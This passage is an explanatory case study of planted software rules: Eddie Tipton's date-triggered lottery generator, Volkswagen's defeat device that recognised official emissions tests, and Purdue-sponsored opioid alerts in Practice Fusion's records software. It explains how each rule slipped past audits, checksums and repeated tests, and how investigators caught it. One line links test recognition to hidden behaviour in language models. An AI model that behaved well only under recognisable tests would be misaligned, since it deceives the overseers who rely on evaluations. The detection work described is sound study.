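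A toy formula might multiply the seed by 17, add 11 and keep the last two digits, then do the same to the result. From a seed of 42 it gives 25, then 36, then 23. The numbers look haphazard, but anyone who knows the formula and the seed can work them out before the draw. The same is true of the much more complicated formulas in real generators, so a draw is unpredictable only if its seed is.

Forgrave explains in *The man who cracked the lottery* that the association's machines took their seed from a Geiger counter, which measured radiation in the surrounding air. Nobody can predict that reading. On certain dates, Tipton's rule replaced the reading with a seed he could work out himself.

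### The rule and its dates

The fullest description of the rule is in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), which relies on an examination of three machines that the Wisconsin Lottery had used. The rule applied only to draws held after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year. For those draws, the altered program built its seeds from facts available to Tipton, such as the range of numbers in the game and the name of the machine. At all other times the machine drew numbers normally.

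In an ordinary year the three days are 27 May, 23 November and 29 December. The program counted days from the start of the year, so in a leap year each date fell one day earlier. Press accounts often say that the rule worked only outside leap years, but the examiners found an affected draw on 22 November 2008.

Forgrave reports that for one draw of Hot Lotto, a game sold in about fifteen states, the rule cut the possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred, but Tipton still didn't know exactly which numbers would come up. Before an affected draw, he set a test computer to the right date and time, ran the program repeatedly, and wrote down the sets of numbers it produced, and somebody then had to play every set.

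Houston Press puts Tipton's list for a 2007 draw of Megabucks, a Wisconsin game, at between 160 and 400 sets of numbers. Players choose six numbers from 49, which allows 13,983,816 combinations. Someone who played 400 random sets would win the jackpot about once in 35,000 draws, while someone who played Tipton's whole list would expect to win it the first time.

The draws below come from the Wisconsin complaint and from the *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), which a player filed against the association in the Iowa District Court for Polk County.

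| Draw | Day of year | Game | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 23 November 2005 | 327 | Colorado Lotto | A friend of Tommy Tipton collected $568,990 |
| Sat 29 December 2007 | 363 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes's company collected $783,258 after tax |
| Sat 22 November 2008 | 327 | Wisconsin Megabucks | No known win by Tipton's associates |
| Wed 27 May 2009 | 147 | Wisconsin Megabucks | No known win by Tipton's associates |
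| Wed 29 December 2010 | 363 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes had the winning numbers but did not play them |
| Wed 29 December 2010 | 363 | Kansas 2x2 | Two friends of Tipton claimed $44,000 |
| Wed 29 December 2010 | 363 | Hot Lotto | Iowa refused to pay the $16.5 million jackpot |
| Wed 23 November 2011 | 327 | Hot Lotto (Oklahoma ticket) | An associate claimed $907,715 |

The player's petition gives the date of the 2009 Wisconsin draw as 27 May 2008, which was a Tuesday and the 148th day of the year. Neither the weekday nor the day number meets the trigger's conditions, so the complaint's date must be right.

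The Wisconsin list may also be incomplete. The state received its machines in autumn 2004 and retired them in autumn 2013. If Megabucks kept to its Wednesday and Saturday schedule, four more draws in that period met the conditions, on 23 November 2005, 27 May 2006, 23 November 2011 and 26 May 2012. The complaint omits them without explanation. The first two may have come before the altered file reached Wisconsin, since Tipton helped update the software there in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won. That would not explain the omission of the 2011 and 2012 draws.

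### What a random check would have found

A game with draws every Wednesday and Saturday has about 104 a year. Three days in 365 have one of the chosen numbers, so about 0.8 percent of draws are affected, an average of 0.86 a year. Because of the weekdays the three dates fall on, a year that begins on a Wednesday has no affected draw and every other year has exactly one.

If an auditor picks 50 past draws at random, each has a 362 in 365 chance of being clean. The chance that all 50 are clean is 362/365 to the 50th power, or about 66 percent, so the auditor has about a 34 percent chance of picking at least one affected draw. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs about 363 draws, or three and a half years' worth.

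Someone examining an affected draw would probably see nothing wrong with it. The winning numbers on 29 December 2007 were 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49, and a machine that had not been tampered with was as likely to produce that set as any other. An auditor who pulls the file of a wrongly refused loan applicant can see an income that should have earned approval, but a single lottery draw has no correct result to compare it with. Statistical tests look for patterns across many draws, such as one number turning up too often, and one affected draw a year is too few to create a detectable pattern.

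Testing the machines directly during office hours would also have failed. Testers could have run a million draws on 29 December and found nothing, because the rule did not act before 8 p.m. Unlike Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected tests, Tipton's rule did not need to, because testers were so unlikely to run a draw on the right date and at the right hour by chance.

An auditor could have tested for a date trigger by changing the computer's clock, as Tipton did, but he would first have had to suspect that the date mattered. If he ran 100 test draws for each evening of two consecutive years, he would need 73,000 draws, which is little work for a computer. On an untampered Megabucks machine, the chance that 100 draws include a repeated set of six numbers is about 1 in 2,800. If the draws came from only 400 sets, he should expect about 12 matching pairs. A dozen on a single evening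 could not be luck, though one repeat somewhere in the two years could be.

### The file that went for checking

The association sent the code for new machines to an outside body for verification before lotteries used the machines. The Wisconsin examiners found that the file on the machines differed from the one the association had submitted, so even a line-by-line review of the submitted code could have missed the rule.

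This gap can occur with any system that one organisation approves and another installs. *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements Version 1.2* (2016) describes how Gaming Laboratories International, a testing firm not known to have checked these machines, evaluates a number generator by reading its source code and statistically analysing its output. If the altered file had been in the package, reading the code would probably have exposed Tipton's rule, but analysing the output probably would not have.

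The only detailed account of how the altered file got onto the machines comes from Rhodes, who spoke to Wisconsin and Iowa prosecutors in December 2015. According to Rhodes, Tipton said he had installed his own version while an outside auditor was monitoring the work online, and that it passed for the legitimate one. Rhodes also said that anyone who later copied the software onto another machine would copy the rule with it. This account is second-hand, and Rhodes was facing charges and hoping for leniency. But it agrees with the mismatch the examiners found and would explain how a single act of tampering produced wins in five states.

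According to Houston Press, the two Hot Lotto computers in the Iowa draw room sat in locked acrylic cases, with no internet connection, under constant video surveillance. Four people held the keys. Draw managers tossed a coin to decide which computer's numbers to use. Before each draw, staff verified the software's checksum. The Iowa Supreme Court's opinion in *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, published on FindLaw, notes that they made no more detailed check.

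Most of these measures guarded against tampering with a machine shortly before a draw. They offered little protection against a rule that was already in the software when it was delivered, and a checksum can only show that a file matches the version staff compare it with. Tipton also did much of the security work. He was sometimes in Wisconsin during the lottery's twice-yearly security audits, and Artful Living reports that he spent a week at the Maine Lottery doing a security audit himself.

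In June 2016 the association told a US senator that none of the machines then in use ran software developed by Tipton, and that it had added cameras, motion detectors and other security measures. But cameras had already been recording the Iowa draw room for years, and they would not have revealed a difference between two files. A law firm that completed an inquiry for the association that March focused more on why the fraud had happened than on how it worked.

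### An FBI inquiry that stopped at the cash

Eddie Tipton was nearly exposed within weeks of the first rigged draw. Three tickets shared Colorado's $4.5 million jackpot in November 2005. A friend of Tommy Tipton claimed the prize for one of them, kept 10 percent and gave Tommy the rest. On 31 December, Tommy, a justice of the peace in rural Texas, showed piles of new banknotes to Tom Bargas, a fireworks seller, and asked to swap them for used notes from Bargas's customers.

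Bargas told the police. According to the Associated Press' *FBI Missed Rigged Jackpot In 2006 Before Lottery Scheme Grew*, the FBI suspected money laundering and asked Bargas to record a conversation. On the recording, Tommy said he had won the lottery while hunting for Bigfoot in Colorado and wanted to hide the money from his wife. The FBI interviewed Tommy, the friend and lottery officials, accepted the story and closed the matter.

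The agents never learned that Tommy's brother, Eddie, had built the machine that picked the numbers. Bargas knew that Eddie worked in the lottery industry but did not think it worth mentioning. Months earlier, he had heard someone joke to Eddie that he could use his job to rig the lottery, and Eddie had laughed.

Rob Sand, the Iowa prosecutor who later took the case, wrote that suspecting a rigged lottery "would have seemed harebrained at the time". That is a reasonable defence of the agents, who were looking into suspicious cash and found a real lottery win behind it. But the winner had secretly collected the jackpot through a friend, and if the agents had asked the lottery who had access to the drawing machine, his surname would have come up.

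Two of the three winning tickets had numbers that the buyers had chosen by hand, although winners far more often let the terminal choose. Investigators later suspected that both tickets were connected to the scheme. The lottery paid all three, so the third winner, a Colorado resident who had let a machine pick the numbers, may have received a third of the jackpot when they should have received all of it.

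### A jackpot that nobody would put a name to

On 23 December 2010 Tipton, wearing a hood, bought a Hot Lotto ticket at a Des Moines petrol station. Six days later it won $16.5 million. The association's employees could not collect prizes, so he gave the ticket to Rhodes, who tried to cash it through a series of lawyers.

In November 2011 a Canadian named Philip Johnston phoned the Iowa Lottery with the ticket's correct serial number. When asked what he had worn when he bought it, he described a sports coat and flannel trousers, which did not match the shop's video. He later admitted he was acting for someone else. On 29 December, less than two hours before the one-year deadline, a Des Moines law firm presented the ticket for a trust in Belize. The firm would not say who had bought it, and the lottery refused to pay.

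The prize in Wisconsin had been easier to collect. Rhodes claimed the 2007 Megabucks prize in his own name but asked the lottery to pay a company he had set up. The request led to a civil case, and a court ordered payment to the company. Neither the lottery nor the court had any apparent reason to question the draw. Iowa's lottery had no evidence that its draw was rigged either, but it insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket, and Sand later credited that insistence with bringing down the scheme.

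The criminal investigation then moved slowly. On 9 October 2014 the state released the video, and within a week an employee of the Maine Lottery had recognised Tipton's voice. Several of Tipton's colleagues recognised it too. According to Artful Living, one of them, Jason Maher, set out to prove that the buyer was somebody else. He compared the recording with Tipton's voice on his own home security system, then measured the shop's floor tiles and shelves to estimate the buyer's height, but both tests pointed to Tipton.

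Iowa charged Tipton in January 2015. Prosecutors could show that he had bought the ticket and that it had passed to his best friend, but they couldn't examine either Hot Lotto computer because the association had routinely retired and wiped both. They suggested that he had installed a self-deleting program on 20 November 2010, when he went into the draw room to change the clocks. The room's camera had recorded only about one second in every minute that day. His lawyer compared the prosecutor to a ghost hunter who treats the lack of any trace as proof of a ghost. In July 2015 the jury convicted Tipton on both counts.

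The jury correctly found that Tipton had cheated, but the explanation it heard was probably wrong. The rule found in Wisconsin had not deleted itself, and Tipton had been using a date trigger for about five years before he changed those clocks.

### Replaying four draws

After the trial, a caller from Texas told Sand that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery about ten years earlier. Investigators gathered records of roughly 45,000 winning tickets from across the country and looked for names that also appeared in Tipton's phone records or among his Facebook friends. In September 2015 they found Rhodes and the Wisconsin prize.

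Wisconsin had not wiped its three machines, which had been in locked storage since autumn 2013. In an interview for A&E Crime + Investigation's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022), Sand said that every other association computer from around 2010 that investigators located had been wiped. A state agent collected Wisconsin's machines on 25 September 2015, and on 7 January 2016 Sand received a 21-line plain-language summary of part of the rule. Tipton had not hidden the code inside the file, so an examiner who knew what to look for could read it.

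The examiners then searched Wisconsin's past Megabucks draws for dates that met the trigger and listed four, one each year from 2007 to 2010. When they recreated the conditions of each draw on the original machines, the machines produced exactly the numbers the lottery had announced years before.

A machine that draws at random has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of repeating a given Megabucks result. Even if the examiners had needed 400 attempts for each draw, the chance of matching all four by luck would be less than one in a billion billion. Replaying four draws could therefore show that the results were predictable, which studying the winning numbers could not. Identifying who was responsible required other evidence, such as Rhodes's statement and Tipton's role in writing the software. Nobody could replay the Hot Lotto draw that had started the investigation, because Iowa's machines no longer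 held the program.

The rule's first known effect was in November 2005. It survived for a little over nine years if exposure means the first public charge that Tipton had tampered with a draw, in January 2015, and just over ten if it means the discovery of the code itself. The Wisconsin copy stopped running when the machines left service in 2013, but it went undetected for another two years while they were in storage. The 2006 cash inquiry could count as the earliest warning, although it concerned the money and nobody had yet connected it with the machines.

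### The overturned conviction and the guilty plea

Unjustified delays had already put the first case against Tipton at risk by the time investigators understood the rule. Iowa's Supreme Court overturned his conviction because of those delays on 23 June 2017, according to the Associated Press' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017).

Iowa normally had three years to bring a tampering charge. The court held that any tampering was complete by December 2010, so the charge filed in January 2015 was more than a year late. The law allowed extra time for fraud, but only if the state had investigated with due diligence. According to the opinion on FindLaw, investigators learned of Johnston in November 2011 but did not interview him until August 2013. They waited until June 2014 to travel to Texas to look for Rhodes and his lawyer, and another four months before releasing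 the video. One agent blamed his workload, which included dozens of voter fraud cases. The court was not persuaded and dismissed the tampering charge.

The other charge was for fraudulently trying to redeem the ticket. The last attempt, when the trust's lawyers met lottery officials on 17 January 2012, fell two days inside the three-year limit. The court ordered a new trial on that charge because the jury might have based its verdict on earlier attempts that fell outside the limit. It still wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tipton had bought the ticket and tampered with the machines.

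The ruling made little practical difference, because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty over jackpots in other states. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin that month, and on 29 June he admitted in an Iowa court to ongoing criminal conduct. Boshart (2017), in *Tipton brothers plead guilty to lottery scam*, reports that he told the judge he had written the code without knowing whether he would ever use it, and described it as an experiment that "just continued to exist" until he took advantage of it. If that is true, he planted the rule before he had decided to steal anything, sometime between joining the association in 2003 and the Colorado draw in 2005.

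The brothers agreed to repay about $3 million, and Tommy received 75 days in jail. In August 2017 an Iowa judge sentenced Eddie to up to 25 years in prison. He was released in July 2022 (Robinson, 2022, *Man Who Pleaded Guilty In Lottery Rigging Scandal Released After 5 Years*).

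## Volkswagen's emissions software, and how it recognised a test

Volkswagen's planted rule controlled diesel engines rather than scoring or selecting people, but it is included here because it is the best documented case of a rule designed to behave well when tested. During an official emissions test, the car's software ran the exhaust treatment at full strength. On the road it cut the treatment back, and the car could emit 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help to form smog. Senior managers approved the rule, whereas the lottery's security director had hidden his from his employer.

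The fullest account is a statement of facts attached to Volkswagen's January 2017 *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice. The statement, which Volkswagen accepted as true, covers about 585,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cars sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015.

### The official test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car in the United States, and a separate one from the California Air Resources Board to sell it in California. It has to apply again for every model year and include the results of a standard test. In the test, a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place.

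*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the main American test pattern, FTP-75. It imitates a city trip with frequent stops, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km, at an average of 34 km/h. Regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test and compare cars fairly. Manufacturers can therefore also work out exactly how far a car under test will have travelled after each second, and few real journeys would match those distances.

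US rules also required manufacturers to list and justify every feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to readings such as temperature or speed, according to a briefing from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen did not declare its rule, and a regulator could not tell from the list that anything was missing.

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where a much stricter NOx limit took full effect with model year 2007. The managers in charge of the new engine realised they could not meet the limit with a car that enough people would buy. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general put the filter's life at 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required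 120,000.

### How the software told a test from a journey

Contag and colleagues worked out the rule from copies of the engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software ran on the engine control unit, a small computer made by the German supplier Bosch. The documents call the rule the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests it dealt with engine noise. The rule produced a 1 for a test and a 0 for normal driving.

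When the engine started, the software set the value to 1 if the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Almost any start met these conditions, so the software initially treated nearly every trip as a test.

The software then looked for signs that the car was not being tested, using the time since the car had set off and the distance it had covered. For each test pattern, it stored a band of distances, with a minimum and a maximum for every moment. Once the car's distance fell outside a band, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. When it had ruled out every stored test, it changed the value to 0. A 2009 version had seven bands and a later one had ten.

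A car covers about 2.8 km in five minutes at the average speed of the FTP-75 test, but 10 km at 120 km/h on a motorway, which is farther than a car would travel in any city test in that time.

Other parts of the engine software read the value and chose between two groups of settings, which controlled how much fuel the engine injected and how much exhaust gas it recirculated, among other things. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, wrote a different version for its larger 3-litre engines. Cars with these engines clean their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water, and the software injected less of it on the road than in a test. Audi could therefore fit a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more boot space, and customers could drive further between services.

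Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code in the control unit, but strong evidence that Bosch created the test detection and that Volkswagen enabled it by filling in the numbers, including the time and distance bands. Much of the rule was therefore in the settings. Someone who read only the code would have seen that it compared time and distance, but not that the bands followed official tests.

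### Objections inside the company

Volkswagen's engineers borrowed the idea from Audi. On 17 May 2006, one of them emailed colleagues a description of Audi's software. He warned that the function was "pure" cycle-beating, the industry's term for cheating an emissions test, and that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project.

That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their supervisors, objected to the rule and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November 2006, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the rule. Six weeks later, he emailed colleagues photographs of himself with California's governor, taken at an event where he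 had promoted the cars as "green diesel". The first cars with the rule were from model year 2009.

Part failures in customers' cars nearly exposed the rule in 2012. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the exhaust system than it was designed to take. The software treated every trip as a test until the driving showed otherwise. This default protected Volkswagen from failing a real test, but it also kept the car in the cleaner mode whenever an ordinary trip happened to stay inside a band used to recognise a test.

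In July 2012 the engineers explained the problem to two more senior managers, using a document that showed how the rule worked. Each manager told them to destroy the document. The engineers then reversed the default, so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognised a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Some employees objected to this as well, but the head of engine development approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen put the new software in new cars and later installed it in older ones during servicing, telling customers that the update was an improvement.

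Contag and colleagues found a steering check in four versions of the software for the Volkswagen Passat, apparently released in December 2014, when California was already investigating. The software ruled out certain tests if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second. One of the bands had become so wide that it fitted ten official tests. It would also have fitted many ordinary trips, so the software needed the steering check to distinguish those trips from tests.

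Engineers raised concerns with their superiors in 2006, 2007 and 2012–13. The US Department of Justice's statement of facts mentions nobody telling a regulator before August 2015. At St George's, too, a junior employee's warning had gone no further than his manager. The Volkswagen managers who received the warnings could have stopped the rule but chose to keep it.

### Three cars on Californian roads

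Researchers at the European Union's Joint Research Centre found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx that European limits allowed. This prompted ICCT to commission West Virginia University to road-test diesel cars in the United States. Slides by test team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) date the first contact, through the measuring-equipment maker Horiba, to November 2012. Thiruvengadam (2019), another member, reports that the team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and that "serendipity played a major role".

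*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 15 May 2014) reports tests of three cars with a Horiba OBS-2200, a portable analyser that travels in the car and measures its exhaust continuously. The five routes included a motorway, a mountain road and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The team also tested two of the cars on rollers at California's certification laboratory.

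| Car | NOx treatment | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap that stores NOx | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 0.4 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The team also drove car B for almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. On flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, they stayed below it.

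Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises NOx, while the road tests started with a warm engine. This difference should have lowered the road results. The team had also compared the portable analyser with laboratory instruments. Even so, they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

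The West Virginia University report did not name the manufacturers, but the university identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

### Why repeating the official test had not worked

By model year 2015, Volkswagen had put its 2-litre diesels through seven annual rounds of certification. Each round used the same published patterns on the same kind of rollers, and the software was designed to recognise those conditions, so seven rounds revealed no more about the cars' behaviour on the road than one did. If the rounds had been independent, each with a 30 percent chance of exposing the rule, the chance of all seven missing it would have been about 8 percent.

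Regulators also tested cars that customers had driven for at least 50,000 miles, but Thompson and colleagues note that these tests took place on rollers too. US rules required on-road checks for heavy vehicles but not for passenger cars.

Unlike the lottery rule, Volkswagen's rule was active during nearly all ordinary driving. An inspector who had measured the exhaust on a few random trips would probably have found the excess emissions on the first day. The rule could stay hidden only as long as examiners tested under conditions the software could recognise, a weakness that also matters when researchers look for hidden behaviour in language models.

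During the road tests, real traffic, hills and bends took the cars outside the stored bands, so the software switched to road mode as designed. The team did not have to defeat the software or even suspect a planted rule.

Their comparison resembled a paired test, but speed, slope, weather and driving style all changed at once, so the results could not show which difference was responsible. Volkswagen used that uncertainty to delay the investigation.

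### Sixteen months of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the road test results in March 2014, before publication. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for regulators. In April, their presentation to a senior manager included the fines Volkswagen could face for each car if regulators found the rule. Managers decided to hide the rule while appearing to cooperate.

California's regulators ran further tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. On 1 October 2014 Volkswagen employees told them that the extra NOx came from driving patterns and technical problems. Over the following months the company offered repairs and software changes that did not address the real cause.

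In January 2015 the regulators told Audi they would not approve its 2016 3-litre models until it confirmed that these did not have the same problem as the 2-litre cars. Audi falsely assured them of this on 24 March, and they approved the models the next day. They kept pressing Volkswagen about the 2-litre cars, for which they had measurements the company could not explain.

Volkswagen faced losing sales when regulators threatened to withhold certification for its 2016 models as well. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script that would keep the rule concealed at a meeting in California the next day. An employee disobeyed his instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to regulators that the rule existed on 3 September, and the EPA made it public on 18 September.

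The 3-litre version lasted slightly longer. The EPA accused Volkswagen over those cars on 2 November, and the company denied the accusation the same day. On 19 November, Audi conceded that one of its undeclared features met the legal definition of a defeat device, the American term for a feature that unjustifiably weakens emission controls in normal use.

About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi had meanwhile destroyed evidence by deleting thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. Before Volkswagen ordered employees to preserve documents, one of its lawyers had suggested that engineers check what they had, and several took this as advice to delete it.

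Counting from the first American sales in 2009 to September 2015, the rule survived for about six years. The figure could be closer to seven, because model-year 2009 cars may have reached dealers in 2008. The rule was exposed almost nine years after the decision of November 2006 and 16 months after the university's report. The road tests gave regulators evidence that something was wrong, but they got an explanation only after Volkswagen's sales were threatened and an employee was willing to depart from the script.

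### Searching hundreds of software versions

One of Contag's co-authors, Felix Domke, had already helped to analyse the rule in a single car, a Volkswagen Sharan. The group wanted to know how many other versions of the software contained it, so they collected 963 firmware images (copies of the software stored in a control unit) from car enthusiasts and Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They then wrote a program called CurveDiff that examines the code without running it.

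Bosch's engine software has a standard function for looking up a value on a curve. CurveDiff searches for two calls to this function that have the same input but different curves, and checks whether the software uses the two results as lower and upper limits on another quantity. In Volkswagen's rule, the input is time and the limited quantity is distance. CurveDiff then extracts both curves and checks whether a published emissions test fits between them.

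CurveDiff ignores the last 10 percent of each test, because some versions of the rule stopped matching shortly before the end, when a change in emissions would probably go unnoticed. It also doesn't depend on names in the code, so renaming the "acoustic condition" would not have hidden it.

The program successfully analysed 924 images, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 926. Each analysis took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. The program found the rule in 406 images, or 44 percent. At least one band was active in 333 of these, and every band was disabled in the other 73. CurveDiff also confirmed that the rule changed the settings for exhaust recirculation in 247 images. The sample depended on which files the researchers could get, so the 44 percent is not an estimate for all Volkswagens.

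Contag and colleagues found the rule in software images dating from January 2009 to October 2016, counting only those whose date and model they could establish. Some were therefore released up to a year after Volkswagen's admission. This does not prove that those cars were still cheating, since they describe the 406 as potential defeat devices and note that other conditions may affect how the rule operates.

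This search was fast because the researchers already knew what to look for. CurveDiff looks for time and distance bands, so it would miss a rule based on something else. Contag and colleagues found one such rule by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose software cleaned the car's NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, long enough to cover the standard European test. When the paper appeared, Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged any defeat device.

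Some of General Motors' Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995 had an even simpler rule. Their software let the engine emit more carbon monoxide when the air conditioning was on, and official tests at the time were run with it off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Two decades before Volkswagen's admission, then, regulators had already dealt with software that behaved differently outside test conditions.

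### High emissions without a secret rule

A car can exceed the limits on the road without a hidden test detector. After Volkswagen's admission, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. The University of Michigan reports that about 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. Manufacturers generally did not deny that their software reduced emission control, but argued that the law allowed it, for example to protect the engine.

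Courts have accepted much of this defence. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled largely in favour of Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. Jervis's *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0* reports that the court found no evidence of cheat devices, with a couple of small exceptions.

High emissions on the road, like the gap in pass rates at Tokyo, therefore don't establish that anyone planted a rule. A true paired test would give better evidence of the cause. With Volkswagen's updated software, for instance, a tester could have run the official speed pattern on rollers twice, turning the steering wheel only during the second run. Hills or weather could hardly have explained a jump in NOx. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for identifying suspicious software through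 vehicle tests, without access to the code, and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

### The courts, eleven years on

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* also announced charges against six executives and employees.

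Cases against individuals in Germany have taken much longer. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. In *Zwei neue Prozesse zum Dieselskandal bei Volkswagen*, the news agency dpa reported that two further trials, with ten more defendants, were planned for November 2026. The second, with six defendants, opened on 24 November and is the fifth criminal trial over the affair, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* describes it as the last.

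In 2021 Volkswagen reached a settlement with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, over his liability for the affair, and its shareholders approved it. A higher regional court in Celle declared the settlement invalid on 14 October 2026, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Stadler was to pay €4.1 million of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

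## Paid-for opioid alerts in medical records software, 2016–2019

For almost three years, a medical records program used across the United States prompted doctors to assess their patients' pain and showed a menu of treatments that included strong opioids. Doctors saw the prompts every day but did not know that an opioid maker had paid nearly $1 million for them, or that its marketing staff had helped design them.

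The program came from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors' offices its software for free and sold advertising and sponsorship to drug companies. Its products included clinical decision support, which consists of rules that show a doctor an alert when a patient's record contains certain data. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days (2020) describes an alert, sponsored by the drug company Merck, that told doctors when a patient was due for vaccines. Sponsored alerts were legal if they followed medical guidelines.

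Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion in November 2020.

### What set the alert off

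The "pain alert" consisted of three alerts, which went live on about 6 July 2016. Doctors recorded pain on a scale from zero to ten.

| Alert | When it appeared | What it prompted the doctor to do |
|---|---|---|
| First | During a visit | Record a pain score |
| Second | Two or more scores of at least 4 within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain | Fill in a questionnaire on how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient |
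| Third | Two scores of at least 4 within four months, or chronic pain and a completed questionnaire | Create a treatment plan |

The doctor filled in the treatment plan from an alphabetical drop-down menu of ten options. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was seventh, after physical therapy and ordinary painkillers and before referral to a specialist. Extended-release opioids, which Purdue wanted to sell more of, are highly addictive. The approved label for Purdue's leading product reserved it for patients whom other treatments could not adequately help.

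The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain less than four months before the launch. It advised doctors to prefer other treatments, to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed any, and to consider extended-release opioids only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The alert offered extended-release opioids to a patient who had never taken an opioid and had twice rated their pain at four out of ten, even if the two scores came from separate short-term complaints.

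Purdue's staff had asked for a menu based on a medical journal article, "plus opioids". The article included a warning that it was not meant as instruction in treating chronic pain. It also listed ways to reduce misuse, such as screening patients for addiction, all of which the companies left out. In their first talks, in 2013, the companies had discussed an alert to screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they did not pursue it.

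### Who approved it

In March 2015 a Practice Fusion salesperson told colleagues that Purdue was worried because doctors were prescribing lower doses. The company's director of national accounts then estimated that an alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues to keep the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

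Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mock-up before he agreed, according to the charges that the US Department of Justice (2020) filed alongside the admitted facts. The director of national accounts added extended-release opioids to the draft for him. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved the change. A Purdue physician also approved the alert, according to the charges. In April 2016 that physician had listed concerns about the project, including that it "can't look as if we are directing information or therapy".

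The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. It also named Purdue as the funder. But a Practice Fusion summary of the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

In April 2014 an employee warned the salesperson that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions had legal implications. The same employee received the sales presentation in September 2015 and forwarded it to a colleague, noting that several things in it were incorrect and adding, "Please do not share. Just be aware". In December 2016, five months after the launch, a Purdue lawyer pointed out that the alert had not been through proper legal review and considered pausing it. Practice Fusion then sent documents for review but left out the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert kept running.

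### 230 million alerts, and perhaps one extra prescription per doctor

The alerts appeared about 230 million times, or roughly 230,000 times a day. By the end of November 2016, they had reached 97,000 healthcare providers and 7.5 million patients.

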